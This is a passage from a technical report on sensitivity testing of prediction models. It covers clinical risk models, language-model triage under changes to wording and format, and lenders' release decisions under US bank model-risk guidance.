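Pias and colleagues propose using fixed medical rules to catch obvious emergencies before the model runs, but they did not test this. Another proposal is to detect patients unlike those in the training data and send them to a doctor, although a strict detector could send too many. The rules seem more practical for single vital signs, because under NEWS a score of 3 points on any one sign already triggers a warning. A developer could also replace the breathing rate with two inputs, the number of breaths per minute above 20 and the number below 12, and use monotonicity constraints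 so that an increase in either cannot lower the predicted risk. The predicted risk could still stay flat when it should rise, so the directional test would still be necessary.

### What generated patients can show

The death labels are the weakest part of the study. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the generated patients, and the researchers labelled the others from published ranges for healthy vital signs. But a reading that needs urgent attention doesn't mean the patient will probably die. A patient with one vital sign at its worst and the rest normal usually has a NEWS total of 3. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* reports that, across more than 8 million published observations, 0.06 per cent of patients with a total below 5 died within 24 hours, compared with 1.78 per cent of those at 5 or more. The generated patients had their bad readings for 48 hours and the models predict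 death at any point in the hospital stay, so the patients' true risk would be higher, but no one knows whether it would exceed 22 per cent.

The cancer labels are even more doubtful. The researchers expected an alarm for any tumour of grade 2 or above, but the breast cancer model raised one for only 7.4 per cent of the grade 3 cases they made from survivors' records. In the real data, however, 81 per cent of patients with grade 3 tumours and 79 per cent of those with grade 4 tumours survived for five years, so a model that raised an alarm for all of them would usually be wrong.

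Some generated patients could hardly exist, because the researchers tried every combination of scores on the three parts of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades a patient's eye, movement and speech responses. They criticise the LSTM for giving a lower risk to a patient with the worst eye and movement responses and perfect speech than to one who is slightly better on the first two. A person who talks normally but can neither open their eyes nor move is so unusual that we can learn little from the model's answer.

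The gradient method is also poorly suited to finding blind spots. It starts from a survivor and increases the LSTM's error by raising the predicted risk, so it changes the readings to which the LSTM already responds. The LSTM detected 8 of the 12 resulting cases, and the other two models detected 4 each. A search for undersensitivity should instead look for the sickest plausible patient whose predicted risk stays low.

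These objections weaken the percentages much more than the curves. A patient with a temperature of 33 °C is at higher risk than the same patient at 37 °C, whatever the exact figures, so a model that gives both nearly the same risk is responding too little to temperature. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Pias and colleagues, but two other papers offer some support. *Cardiac mortality prediction in patients undergoing PCI* (2025), which studied patients who had a procedure to open blocked heart arteries, also found that models gave too low a risk of death when the readings were life-threatening. *KAISEN* (2026) cites an outside evaluation, on real patients, of a sepsis model widely used in American hospitals. The model missed a large fraction of cases at its recommended threshold, but this could have had other causes, since the evaluation didn't change any inputs.

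A tester can avoid some of the implausible combinations by starting from the records of patients who were ill, so that the readings left unchanged come from a sick person. *Vital Trace* (2026) describes a test that moves bad readings back towards normal, for example by raising an oxygen saturation below 92 per cent to 95, and counts how often the predicted risk falls.

Directional tests can also reveal mistakes in the data. In a pilot on 61 heart patients, Wu and colleagues found that a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.871 lowered its predicted risk of heart disease as a warning sign on the electrocardiogram got worse. They conclude that the model learned a direction that conflicts with medical knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the "disease" and "no disease" labels were swapped. AUC would not have revealed this mistake if it affected both the training and the test data, because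 swapping the labels in both leaves AUC unchanged.

### Rebuilding the model on resampled data

A model can respond in the right direction and still give a patient an unreliable risk estimate, because a slightly different set of training patients would have produced a different model. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, measure this instability by bootstrapping. They randomly draw a new sample of the same size from the original patients, with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. They then repeat every model-building step on the new sample and use the resulting model to predict each original patient's risk. Repeating this at least 200 times gives a range of predictions for each patient.

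They applied the method to records of heart attack patients, about 7 per cent of whom died within 30 days. The last column of the table is the average difference between a patient's original risk and the risk from the rebuilt models. LASSO is a form of regularisation that shrinks the weights and sets some to zero.

| Model | Patients | Inputs | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40,830 | 7 | 0.0027 |
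| Logistic regression | 300 | 7 | 0.030 |
| Logistic regression | 752 | 27 | 0.038 |
| Logistic regression with LASSO | 752 | 27 | 0.029 |
| Logistic regression with LASSO | 752 | 7 | 0.019 |
| Random forest, default settings | 752 | 7 | 0.047 |
| Random forest, at most three questions deep | 752 | 7 | 0.019 |

The averages hide much larger changes for individuals. With 300 patients, the rebuilt models could give someone with an original risk of 0.5 a new risk anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. These changes barely show in overall performance. For the LASSO model with seven inputs, the AUC stayed between about 0.74 and 0.79, while the estimated risk for a patient originally at 0.4 typically ranged from 0.2 to 0.6. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* reports the same pattern in models of deep vein thrombosis. To measure the effect on decisions, Riley and Collins calculate the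 share of rebuilt models that put a patient on the opposite side of the treatment threshold from the original model.

Smoothing the model's response to its inputs would not fix this, because a logistic regression with seven inputs is already smooth, but its curve shifts with each new sample. The most reliable fix is more data. Statistical error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the full data set, which is 136 times as large as the sample of 300, should give an improvement of about 12 times. The actual improvement was 11 times. Where more patients aren't available, developers can use fewer inputs. Twenty of the 27 inputs in the table were random noise, and leaving them out reduced the LASSO model's average difference by a third. Limiting the depth of the random forest's trees reduced its average difference by more than half.

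Simplifying a model can make it respond too little, because the model most stable under resampling is one that gives everyone nearly the same risk. Heavy shrinkage pulls predictions closer together, and a shallow tree may have no split that identifies a rare emergency. Developers should therefore repeat the directional test after any simplification, and they can also run it on each of the rebuilt models. If those models disagree about a patient who breathes 8 times a minute, the training data probably contain too few such patients, and more records would help. If they all give the same flat curve, more records of the same kind probably won't change it, and the developers need a different type of model or a fixed rule for that range of breathing rates.

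## Language models: changes in wording and format

Hospitals can sort patients' written messages with a language model, a neural network that takes text as input and generates a reply. The input, called the prompt, usually combines an instruction with the text to be assessed. Developers also use language models to classify contracts or score loan applications, although US guidance on model risk at banks excludes generative AI, which includes these models. For a language model, a small input change can be a typo, a paraphrase, a new layout or a different order of answer options.

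The size of a wording change is hard to define. "I can now breathe normally" and "I can not breathe normally" differ by one letter, while "my chest hurts" and "there's a pain behind my ribs" share only the word "my" and mean nearly the same thing. A limit on the number of changed letters or words would allow the first change and forbid the second. A tester could instead compare another network's numerical representations of the texts, but the result would depend on that network's sensitivity.

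Testers therefore choose edits that keep the meaning and require the answer to stay the same:

f(e(x)) = f(x), for every edit e on the list

This is metamorphic testing again. Wu and colleagues specified a direction of change for vital signs, but here the test usually requires the answer to stay the same. Terragni (2026) recommends the method for language models in *From Untestable to Testable* because it needs no labelled answers, which are rarely available in large numbers. As with vital signs, a model that never changes its answer would pass, so the list of edits should also include some that must change the answer, such as inserting "not".

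Someone also has to check that the edits keep the meaning. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made 4,200 French questions harder to read by dropping apostrophes or accents or by replacing letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard. They changed at most about 10 per cent of the words and left all numbers unchanged. Two language models screened every question, three people reviewed 236 of them, and the researchers replaced four.

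### Patient messages with non-clinical edits

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) applied nine kinds of edit to 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from the online forum Reddit. They left out conditions for which the patient's sex matters. They used a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to rewrite the message in an uncertain or "colourful" tone. Simple text rules made the other edits. The typo rule altered 3 per cent of the characters, producing phrases such as "over the pastV feWw days".

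The researchers tested GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med. Each model answered each message three times in free text. Llama-3-8B then extracted three yes-or-no recommendations from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test, referral or similar resource. The table shows how much more often each recommendation changed after an edit than between repeated runs of the original message, in percentage points averaged over the four models.

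| Edit | Manage at home | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks for full stops | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

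Many of the changes reduced the recommended care. All the edits except typos made the models switch to recommending home management more often, by 3.0 to 6.5 percentage points. The effect of typos was small and uncertain. Overall accuracy did not change, so the models must have made fewer errors in the other direction.

After most edits, the models changed their advice about visits more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly dropped a recommendation that a woman see a clinician. In several tests, advice about managing at home changed more often for men, but women were still more often wrongly told to stay at home. With extra spaces, the models made about 7 per cent more errors for women. Similar gaps appeared when Gourabathina and colleagues removed the gender markers and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed.

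They also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style cases, presented as written summaries or as conversations. Each of seven edits lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Capital letters lowered it about as much as a change of gender did, so the drop looks more like a general reaction to altered text than a response to any particular edit.

A doctor might reasonably react to some of these edits too. The patient with the rash begins the colourful version with "Oh god", and distress can be medically relevant. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, therefore compared five models with ten physicians, using the two gender edits and the two changes of tone. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three physicians on 91.7 per cent of decisions about unedited cases, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the tone was colourful.

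The researchers then kept only the cases where an edit did not change the physicians' majority recommendation. Averaged over the four edits, MedGemma-27B lost 1.3 points of accuracy on these cases, Llama-3.3-70B 3.5, GPT-4o 3.6, Qwen2.5-32B 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B 14.2. The physicians' own accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the comparison is biased in their favor because the researchers selected cases where the physicians were consistent. The models' losses are still good evidence that the models reacted to something the physicians did not consider important.

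The two studies found errors in different directions. In the later one, most models recommended too much care, and they often did so more after an edit. The studies tested different models, and a hospital can't assume its own model will err on the safe side.

### FormatSpread and the scoring objection

Research on layout began with older models. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that searches for the best and worst ways to lay out the same prompt. Its grammar breaks a layout into field names, such as "Passage" and "Answer", the separators after them, the spacing between fields, capitalization and numbering style. The program may put "Passage" in capitals or replace the colon after it, but it never changes the word.

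Trying every layout on every question would take too many runs. FormatSpread instead takes a random sample of layouts and keeps a probability curve for the accuracy of each. It then repeats three steps:

1. Draw one plausible accuracy from each layout's curve.
2. Run the layout with the highest draw on a batch of new questions.
3. Update that layout's curve with the number of right and wrong answers.

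The program uses Thompson sampling to choose which layout to test next. It starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, so a layout that gets 14 of 20 questions right has an expected accuracy of 0.68. One that gets 5 right has an expected accuracy of 0.27, and the program will seldom test it again. After using half its budget to look for the best layout, the program searches for the worst in the same way. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts it finds.

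With ten layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points across the models and prompts tested, and the largest was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, with 320 layouts, the median was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. Using a larger model or adding worked examples to the prompt did not remove the problem. These models are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

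The figures also depend on how Sclar and colleagues scored the answers. They mostly treated the valid option with the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model might have written something else in a free reply. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the reported sensitivity to such rigid scoring. They gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt and compared this scoring with a method in which a second language model judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. With probability scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the prompt versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when the second model judged the replies.

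That result is convincing for average accuracy, but gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six collections. Only 73 per cent of the questions got the same mark under all 12 prompts. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where average accuracy hardly moved, 86 per cent did, so whether the model was right depended on the prompt for about one question in seven. Random variation can't explain much of this, because the researchers had the models always choose the most probable next word.

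For triage, the individual answer matters more than the average. The scoring method can matter too, so the test should score answers the same way as the finished system. If a lender's software picks the most probable label, it will have the instability that probability scoring reveals, even if the model would have written a sensible free reply.

### Measurements on newer models

Results from 2026 range from almost no effect to very large ones. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, found almost none. Across 1,037 questions, accuracy stayed within one percentage point for each of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the prompt had no extra instructions, asked for an expert's view or restricted the answer format. These models were right about 98 per cent of the time, which leaves little room for change. If two prompts each give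 2 per cent wrong answers, at most 4 per cent of the questions can switch between right and wrong.

Typos also did little harm in the French test. Misspelling about a tenth of the words, or fewer when the errors were dropped apostrophes, lowered the accuracy of six Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The largest model in each family lost the least accuracy.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's accuracy on five yes-or-no legal classification tasks was between 36 and 67 per cent with the standard prompt, which includes worked examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 exceeded 87 per cent on all five. On one task with 154 cases, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7 per cent of the time with the standard prompt. With a simpler prompt that had no examples, it answered "yes" 45.5 per cent of the time and was right in 92.9 per cent of cases. Removing the examples changes more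 than the layout, but a developer who had tried only the standard prompt would have rejected a usable model.

File formats can have an even larger effect. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) uploaded the same content as plain text, Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), JSON (labelled fields) and CSV (a comma-separated table) to document services based on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long. In 41 per cent of cases, the decision differed between at least two formats. On the task using the Taiwan credit-card data from the Wells Fargo test, the Gemini service changed its decision with the format for 92 per cent of the sampled customers.

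On some tasks, one format caused most of the problems. On medical exam questions, GPT-4o's service gave a different answer from the plain-text version in 1.9 per cent of cases with Markdown, 3.3 per cent with JSON and 65.7 per cent with CSV. Its accuracy with CSV was 52 points lower than with plain text. A gap that large suggests that the service extracted the table badly before the model read it. If so, the natural fix would be to change the file-handling software rather than the model's weights.

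### Telling an edit's effect from randomness

Some of the changes in the 41 per cent figure would have happened without a new format. A language model usually picks each word at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always take the most probable word, commercial services can give different answers to the same prompt. *Merlin* (2026) reports running ten classification prompts three times each at this setting. The score varied on one prompt for GPT-5.1, three for a Llama model, and none for Claude or Gemini.

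A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester runs the unedited prompt again and counts how often the answer changes. For example, a hospital with 1,000 messages could run each one twice unedited, once with typos, and once as a paraphrase that changes about as much of the text as the typos do.

| Second input | Answers that differ from the first run |
|---|---|
| Same message | 40 (4%) |
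| Paraphrase | 90 (9%) |
| Typos | 110 (11%) |

Typos change the answer 7 percentage points more often than rerunning the unchanged message does. To check whether this could be chance, the tester counts the messages whose answer changed in only one of the two comparisons. If 95 changed only with typos and 25 only on the rerun, the difference is 70. That is more than six times its standard error of about √(95 + 25) ≈ 11, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

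The comparison with the paraphrase is less clear. If 70 messages changed only with typos and 50 only with the paraphrase, the difference of 20 is 1.8 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. The hospital has good evidence that typos alter the advice, but not that they alter it more than the paraphrase does.

Testers should also check the direction of the changes. If 85 of the 110 changed answers went from "see a doctor" to "stay at home" and 25 went the other way, the typos led the model to tell 60 more patients to stay at home. Changes caused by randomness alone should split about evenly between the two directions.

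Flip rates have a blind spot where the model is undecided. If the model recommends a visit with probability p before the edit and q after it, two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), while the original and the edited version disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Suppose the model recommends a visit with probability p on the original wording and q on the edited wording. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, two runs of the original disagree 18 per cent of the time, while a run of the original and a run of the edited version disagree 34 per cent of the time, so comparing the two rates shows the edit's effect. With p = 0.5 and q = 1, both rates are 50 per cent, even though the edit makes the model recommend a visit every time instead of half the time. Running each version ten times and comparing how often the model recommends a visit would reveal the change.

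### Sensitivity to gender or to any rewording

The paraphrase in the example comes from a method in *Compared to What?* by Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026). They argue that an edit meant to change only the patient's gender also changes the wording, and that the model may be reacting to the change in wording. On 919 medical exam questions, swapping the gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9 per cent of the time, while paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1 per cent of the time.

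They then reanalysed *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a related collection from Gourabathina's group, using two Llama-3.1 models. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the same prompt did. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect could not be distinguished from that of a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text. Matching that share matters because, on two of the three triage questions, answers flipped more than twice as often when 60 per cent of the text was altered as when 5 per cent was.

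The method can detect a strong effect. When the researchers asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed the answer 87 per cent of the time on the smaller model and 96 per cent on the larger. But the reanalysis used only 100 cases and a strict significance threshold, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of gender. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, which would make the comparison too demanding.

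The result weakens the claim that models are especially sensitive to gender, but it doesn't make the advice more reliable, because a patient's treatment may still depend on how a sentence is phrased. *The Medium is the Message* subtracted the variation between repeated runs but did not compare its edits with paraphrases, so its figures are better evidence of general instability than of a response to each particular edit. The gaps between women and men are a separate matter, since they measure how differently the same edit affects the two groups.

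*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern in tasks where a model has to call the right software tool. Rewording the prompt changed which cases succeeded much more than it changed the average. For Llama-3.1-8B, the variation across matched cases was about 58 times as large with rewording as with repeated runs of the same prompt, so testing with repeats alone would have made the model look very stable.

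### Remedies at the prompt

A user who cannot retrain the model can still put inputs into a standard form, restrict the output, or combine the answers to several prompts. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) requires access to the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning as a service.

Converting inputs to a standard form is the fix with the best evidence and the simplest logic. If a program turns two versions of a message into the same text before the model reads it, only randomness can make the answers differ. Converting everything to lower case would make the upper-case and lower-case versions in Gourabathina's test identical. Typos need a spelling corrector, which is riskier in medicine because it may replace one drug name with another.

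Yu and colleagues used the spelling tool LanguageTool to restore their French questions, then applied temperature scaling, which adjusts the model's stated confidence, not the randomness of its output. Temperature scaling divides each option's score by a constant T before turning the scores into probabilities. If two options have scores of 3 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.95 with T = 1 and 0.82 with T = 2. The two repairs together gave better probabilities than either alone. Temperature scaling never changes which option scores highest, so it can't undo a flip, but it helps a system that refers uncertain cases to a person. It also requires the option probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

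Zhang and colleagues reduced the rate of format-related decision changes for documents by up to 44 per cent with a routing step that controls which format reaches the model. The standard format should be one that gives accurate answers on labelled cases. Converting every file to CSV, for example, would make the format consistent but severely reduce the accuracy of GPT-4o's service.

Restricting the output makes replies easy for software to read, but it is less dependable because it can also change the decision. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three small models 60 cases and asked for either a letter from A to D or a free reply. Free replies were 16.7 points more accurate for Gemma 3 4B, but 10.0 points less accurate for Gemma 3 12B and 6.7 points less accurate for Qwen3-8B, although the last difference could be due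 to chance.

Larger models' responses to format changes are no more uniform. The same paper describes an earlier test with an asthma emergency, in which GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave the right advice in every free reply but in at most 24 per cent of runs that required a letter. Two Claude models showed no such drop. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), requiring a letter improved results on a group of emergency cases. Judges rated half of the free replies as less urgent than an emergency, compared with 20.8 per cent of the letter answers. Many free replies were conditional plans, such as advice to seek emergency care if a symptom got worse, which are hard to score as a single level of urgency.

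Fraile Navarro and colleagues looked for the cause inside the small models. A simple classifier could identify emergencies from the network's internal values about equally well with either output format when it used the values from the patient's message. This information was weaker at the point where the model was about to produce the letter. The format therefore seems to interfere more with choosing the answer than with reading the case. A developer could try having the model write its assessment first and asking for the label in a second step, but would have to test that too. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) gives another reason to test the effect of a format instead of guessing it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3 and 88.7 per cent on hard mathematics problems without restrictions, but their results diverged sharply when the researchers imposed an output format.

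If a model answers with a letter, the order of the options needs its own test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran each case with all 23 other orders of the four options. Reordering shows whether a model always picks the same letter, such as B, or the same answer, such as "see a doctor within two days", whatever its letter. Position alone did not explain the models' choices, but shuffling the options raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy to the level of its free replies.

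Averaging over several prompts resembles randomised smoothing for images. Suppose five prompts each have an independent 80 per cent chance of giving the right answer to a case. The majority is then right 94 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time, so voting makes the answer more consistent but less accurate. Prompts sent to the same model also tend to fail on the same cases, which reduces the benefit. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, voting brought only limited improvement. It requires running the model once for each prompt, but the disagreements are useful because a hospital can refer a message to a nurse when the five answers conflict.

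Fine-tuning for consistent answers would penalize the model during training for responding differently to a message and its paraphrase, much as TRADES does for altered images. None of the studies in this section tried it, so they give no good basis for ranking it above the other repairs. General instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks written as instructions, did not remove the layout effects that Sclar and colleagues found. Consistency training could also make the model undersensitive. If a training paraphrase drops the word "not", for example, the model learns to ignore that word.

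A commercial model service may also change between tests. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had two sets of GPT-5.4-mini results collected about ten weeks apart, and compared prompts only within the later set. A hospital should likewise run the original and edited messages in the same period, and repeat the test when the provider changes the model.

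## The release decision: severity, bank guidance and the EU AI Act

After a perturbation test produces a flip rate or a list of unstable regions, someone has to decide whether to release the model. That person needs to know how many real decisions will change, how much harm each mistake does, who is harmed, and how much harm is acceptable. EU law and guidance from American bank supervisors are both relevant to the decision, but neither sets an acceptable level.

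### Estimating severity

All the figures in this example are invented. A lender receives 50,000 applications a year and refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above a cut-off. Testers have found a region, A, where the predicted risk jumps up and down as the latest credit-card bill rises. Four per cent of applicants lie where an ordinary recording error would flip the decision, and 10 per cent of those records contain such an error. The number of decisions affected each year is therefore

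50,000 × 0.04 × 0.10 = 200

The lender can take the 4 per cent from the perturbation test, provided that the test sample resembles the applicants, but has to find the 10 per cent by checking records against original documents. If staff check 200 records from the region and find 20 with such an error, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 7 to 15 per cent, and the number of affected decisions could be from about 130 to 300. The checked records should come from the region. Self-employed people, for example, may report their income less exactly than others and may also be more common where the model is unstable, in which case an error rate for all applicants would be too low.

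The jagged response causes only some of the 200, because any model with a cut-off has some applicants so close to it that a small error changes the outcome. If a smooth model of equal accuracy would leave 1 per cent of applicants in that position, 50 of the 200 are due to the cut-off itself, and smoothing the model can prevent only the other 150.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are accidental. If loan brokers discover that a slightly different bill turns a refusal into an approval, they will look for that difference, and the 10 per cent no longer applies. Where applicants can control an input, the lender should count everyone in the region who could gain by changing it.

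The next step is to weight the decisions by cost. Suppose an applicant refused in error loses $1,000 through delay and more expensive credit, while the lender loses $200 in profit. Suppose also that an approval made in error costs the borrower $300 and the lender only $900 on average, because most of these borrowers still repay. The table adds two more regions.

| Region | Applicants at risk of a flip | Records with such an error | Refused in error | Approved in error | Cost to lender | Cost to applicants |
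|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: latest bill | 4% | 10% | 60 | 140 | $138,000 | $102,000 |
| B: self-reported income | 1% | 30% | 150 | 0 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| C: small payments | 6% | 3% | 10 | 80 | $74,000 | $34,000 |

Region C contains the most applicants but has the fewest affected decisions, because payment records are seldom wrong. Region A has the most affected decisions and the highest total cost. A lender that counted only its own losses would repair region B last, although B does applicants the most harm. If most of the people in region B belong to one ethnic group, the lender may also have a discrimination problem, which dollar totals would not show.

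Adding up the harm from a model's mistakes works less well when some of them can't be undone. A hospital can't go back and treat a patient whose emergency it missed, whereas a lender can reconsider a refusal. When mistakes can't be undone, a limit on how often the worst failure may happen makes more sense than a total, because many small improvements could outweigh a death in the total.

### Acceptance thresholds

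The lender should choose its limits before it sees the results, since a limit chosen afterwards tends to be one the model meets. Suppose it decides that ordinary recording errors may flip at most 0.5 per cent of decisions, and that no region may cost applicants more than $50,000 a year. The model fails on both limits, because the three regions together account for 440 flips, or 0.88 per cent of decisions, and A and B each exceed the cost limit.

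Two limits are better than one here because a model that concentrates all its mistakes on a few hundred people could still meet the overall rate, and a model with dozens of small faults could still meet the regional limit. Testing cannot determine the 0.5 per cent and $50,000 figures, which are judgements about how much harm is tolerable.

### What American supervisors asked for from 2011

For 15 years, American bank supervisors explicitly recommended sensitivity tests. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017 with technical changes.

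The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to use sensitivity analysis "where appropriate to the particular model" to check that small changes in inputs and parameters move the output within an expected range. An unexpectedly large change "can indicate an unstable model". It also recommends changing several inputs at once to reveal interactions, testing extreme values to find where the model stops being reliable, and repeating these checks periodically after release. The tests that Wells Fargo's staff ran on credit-default models fit this description closely.

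Management was supposed to have a plan for using the results. If a model proved unstable in some circumstances, the supervisors named four responses to consider:

- modify the model
- rely less on its output
- limit its use
- develop a new approach

The lender in the example could modify the model in region A with a monotonicity constraint on the bill, if its experts can agree on the direction of the bill's effect. In region B, it could limit the model's use by requiring staff to verify an applicant's income before any refusal. At $40 per check, verifying the 500 applicants there would cost $20,000 a year. If staff catch nine errors in ten, the checks would prevent 135 wrongful refusals, saving the lender $27,000 and applicants $135,000. The same checks in region C would cost $120,000, more than the total cost of the errors there, and region C is already within the regional limit.

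Relying less on the output could mean combining the score with a second model or a loan officer's opinion. Some banks instead add a safety margin to the output. The supervisors accepted this as a tool but warned that it was no excuse for failing to improve a model. It is a particularly poor remedy for jagged predictions, because adding 0.02 to everyone's predicted risk leaves every jump in place and only changes which applicants are close enough to the cut-off for a jump to matter.

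Under SR 11-7, if validation revealed significant deficiencies in a model, the bank was not to use it, or was to use it "only under very tight constraints", until the bank had resolved them. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank was to reject the model. Validators were generally to be independent of the developers, with enough authority to have their findings acted on. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), refers to "predetermined thresholds of acceptability", though for outcomes and not specifically for sensitivity. Neither document defines a small input change or a large output change, so each bank had to choose its own perturbation budget and limit.

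### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which is shorter. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its central idea is materiality, which depends on a model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Banks assess purpose qualitatively, and a model that helps to manage financial risk or meet a regulatory requirement is generally more material than one that does neither.

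The bank then considers the model's inherent risk, from sources such as its complexity, assumptions and input quality, in light of its materiality. More material models need more rigorous oversight. For an immaterial model, it may be enough to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

Materiality helps a bank decide how thoroughly to test a model, but it can't replace a severity estimate, because a minor model may have an unstable region that affects everyone it scores, while an unstable region in the bank's most important credit model may contain no applicants.

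Materiality also gives little weight to harm outside the bank. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences and measures exposure by the bank's own decisions, so the $150,000 that region B costs applicants would not clearly count. The 2011 definition also centred on the bank, but unlike the new one, it included damage to the bank's reputation, which a scandal over wrongful refusals could cause. Lending laws still protect applicants, but a bank that ranks its models by materiality alone may find a problem like region B late.

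The term "sensitivity analysis" doesn't appear in SR 26-2, although some summaries list it among the recommended validation tools. The guidance's examples of testing are trials on data from outside the training sample or period, comparisons of alternative assumptions and methods, and critical assessment of data and inputs. A bank could reasonably include a perturbation test under the last of these, or run one to find the model's limitations, but it would have to choose that test on its own.

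The guidance also no longer includes the instruction to bar or tightly constrain a deficient model. Validation should now clarify "appropriate use and whether corrective actions may be warranted". Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but if an urgent business need prevents this, they should pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use.

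The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". They note in a footnote that they can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that arise from poor management of model risk. Another footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that can take actions by itself). The guidance still covers logistic regressions, boosted trees and other non-generative models.

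The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), its notice to banks about the change, also withdraws 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. In it, the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

### Flexibility or an explicit test

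The case for the change starts with how supervisors applied the old guidance. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated it as if it had the force of law. Orrick, another law firm, writes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that small banks in particular had faced more prescriptive demands than the agencies intended. The consultancy KPMG argues that the old regime diverted effort to low-risk models and led to tests "designed to check sensitivity and stability testing boxes".

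That last complaint deserves to be taken seriously, because a bank can easily run a sensitivity test that reveals little. It can perturb only inputs that barely affect the output, keep the changes tiny, and report an average that hides the jumps. A bank that has to choose tests to suit its model might do better work than one that repeats the same test on every model.

Supporters of flexibility also cite how quickly AI is changing. ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called in a speech for guidance that can adapt as AI evolves.

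Most published criticism of the guidance concerns its exclusion of newer AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must sort out many of the problems of AI, especially agentic AI, by themselves. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). The leading Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has also asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, though that request concerned AI-enabled risks in general rather than the testing of credit models.

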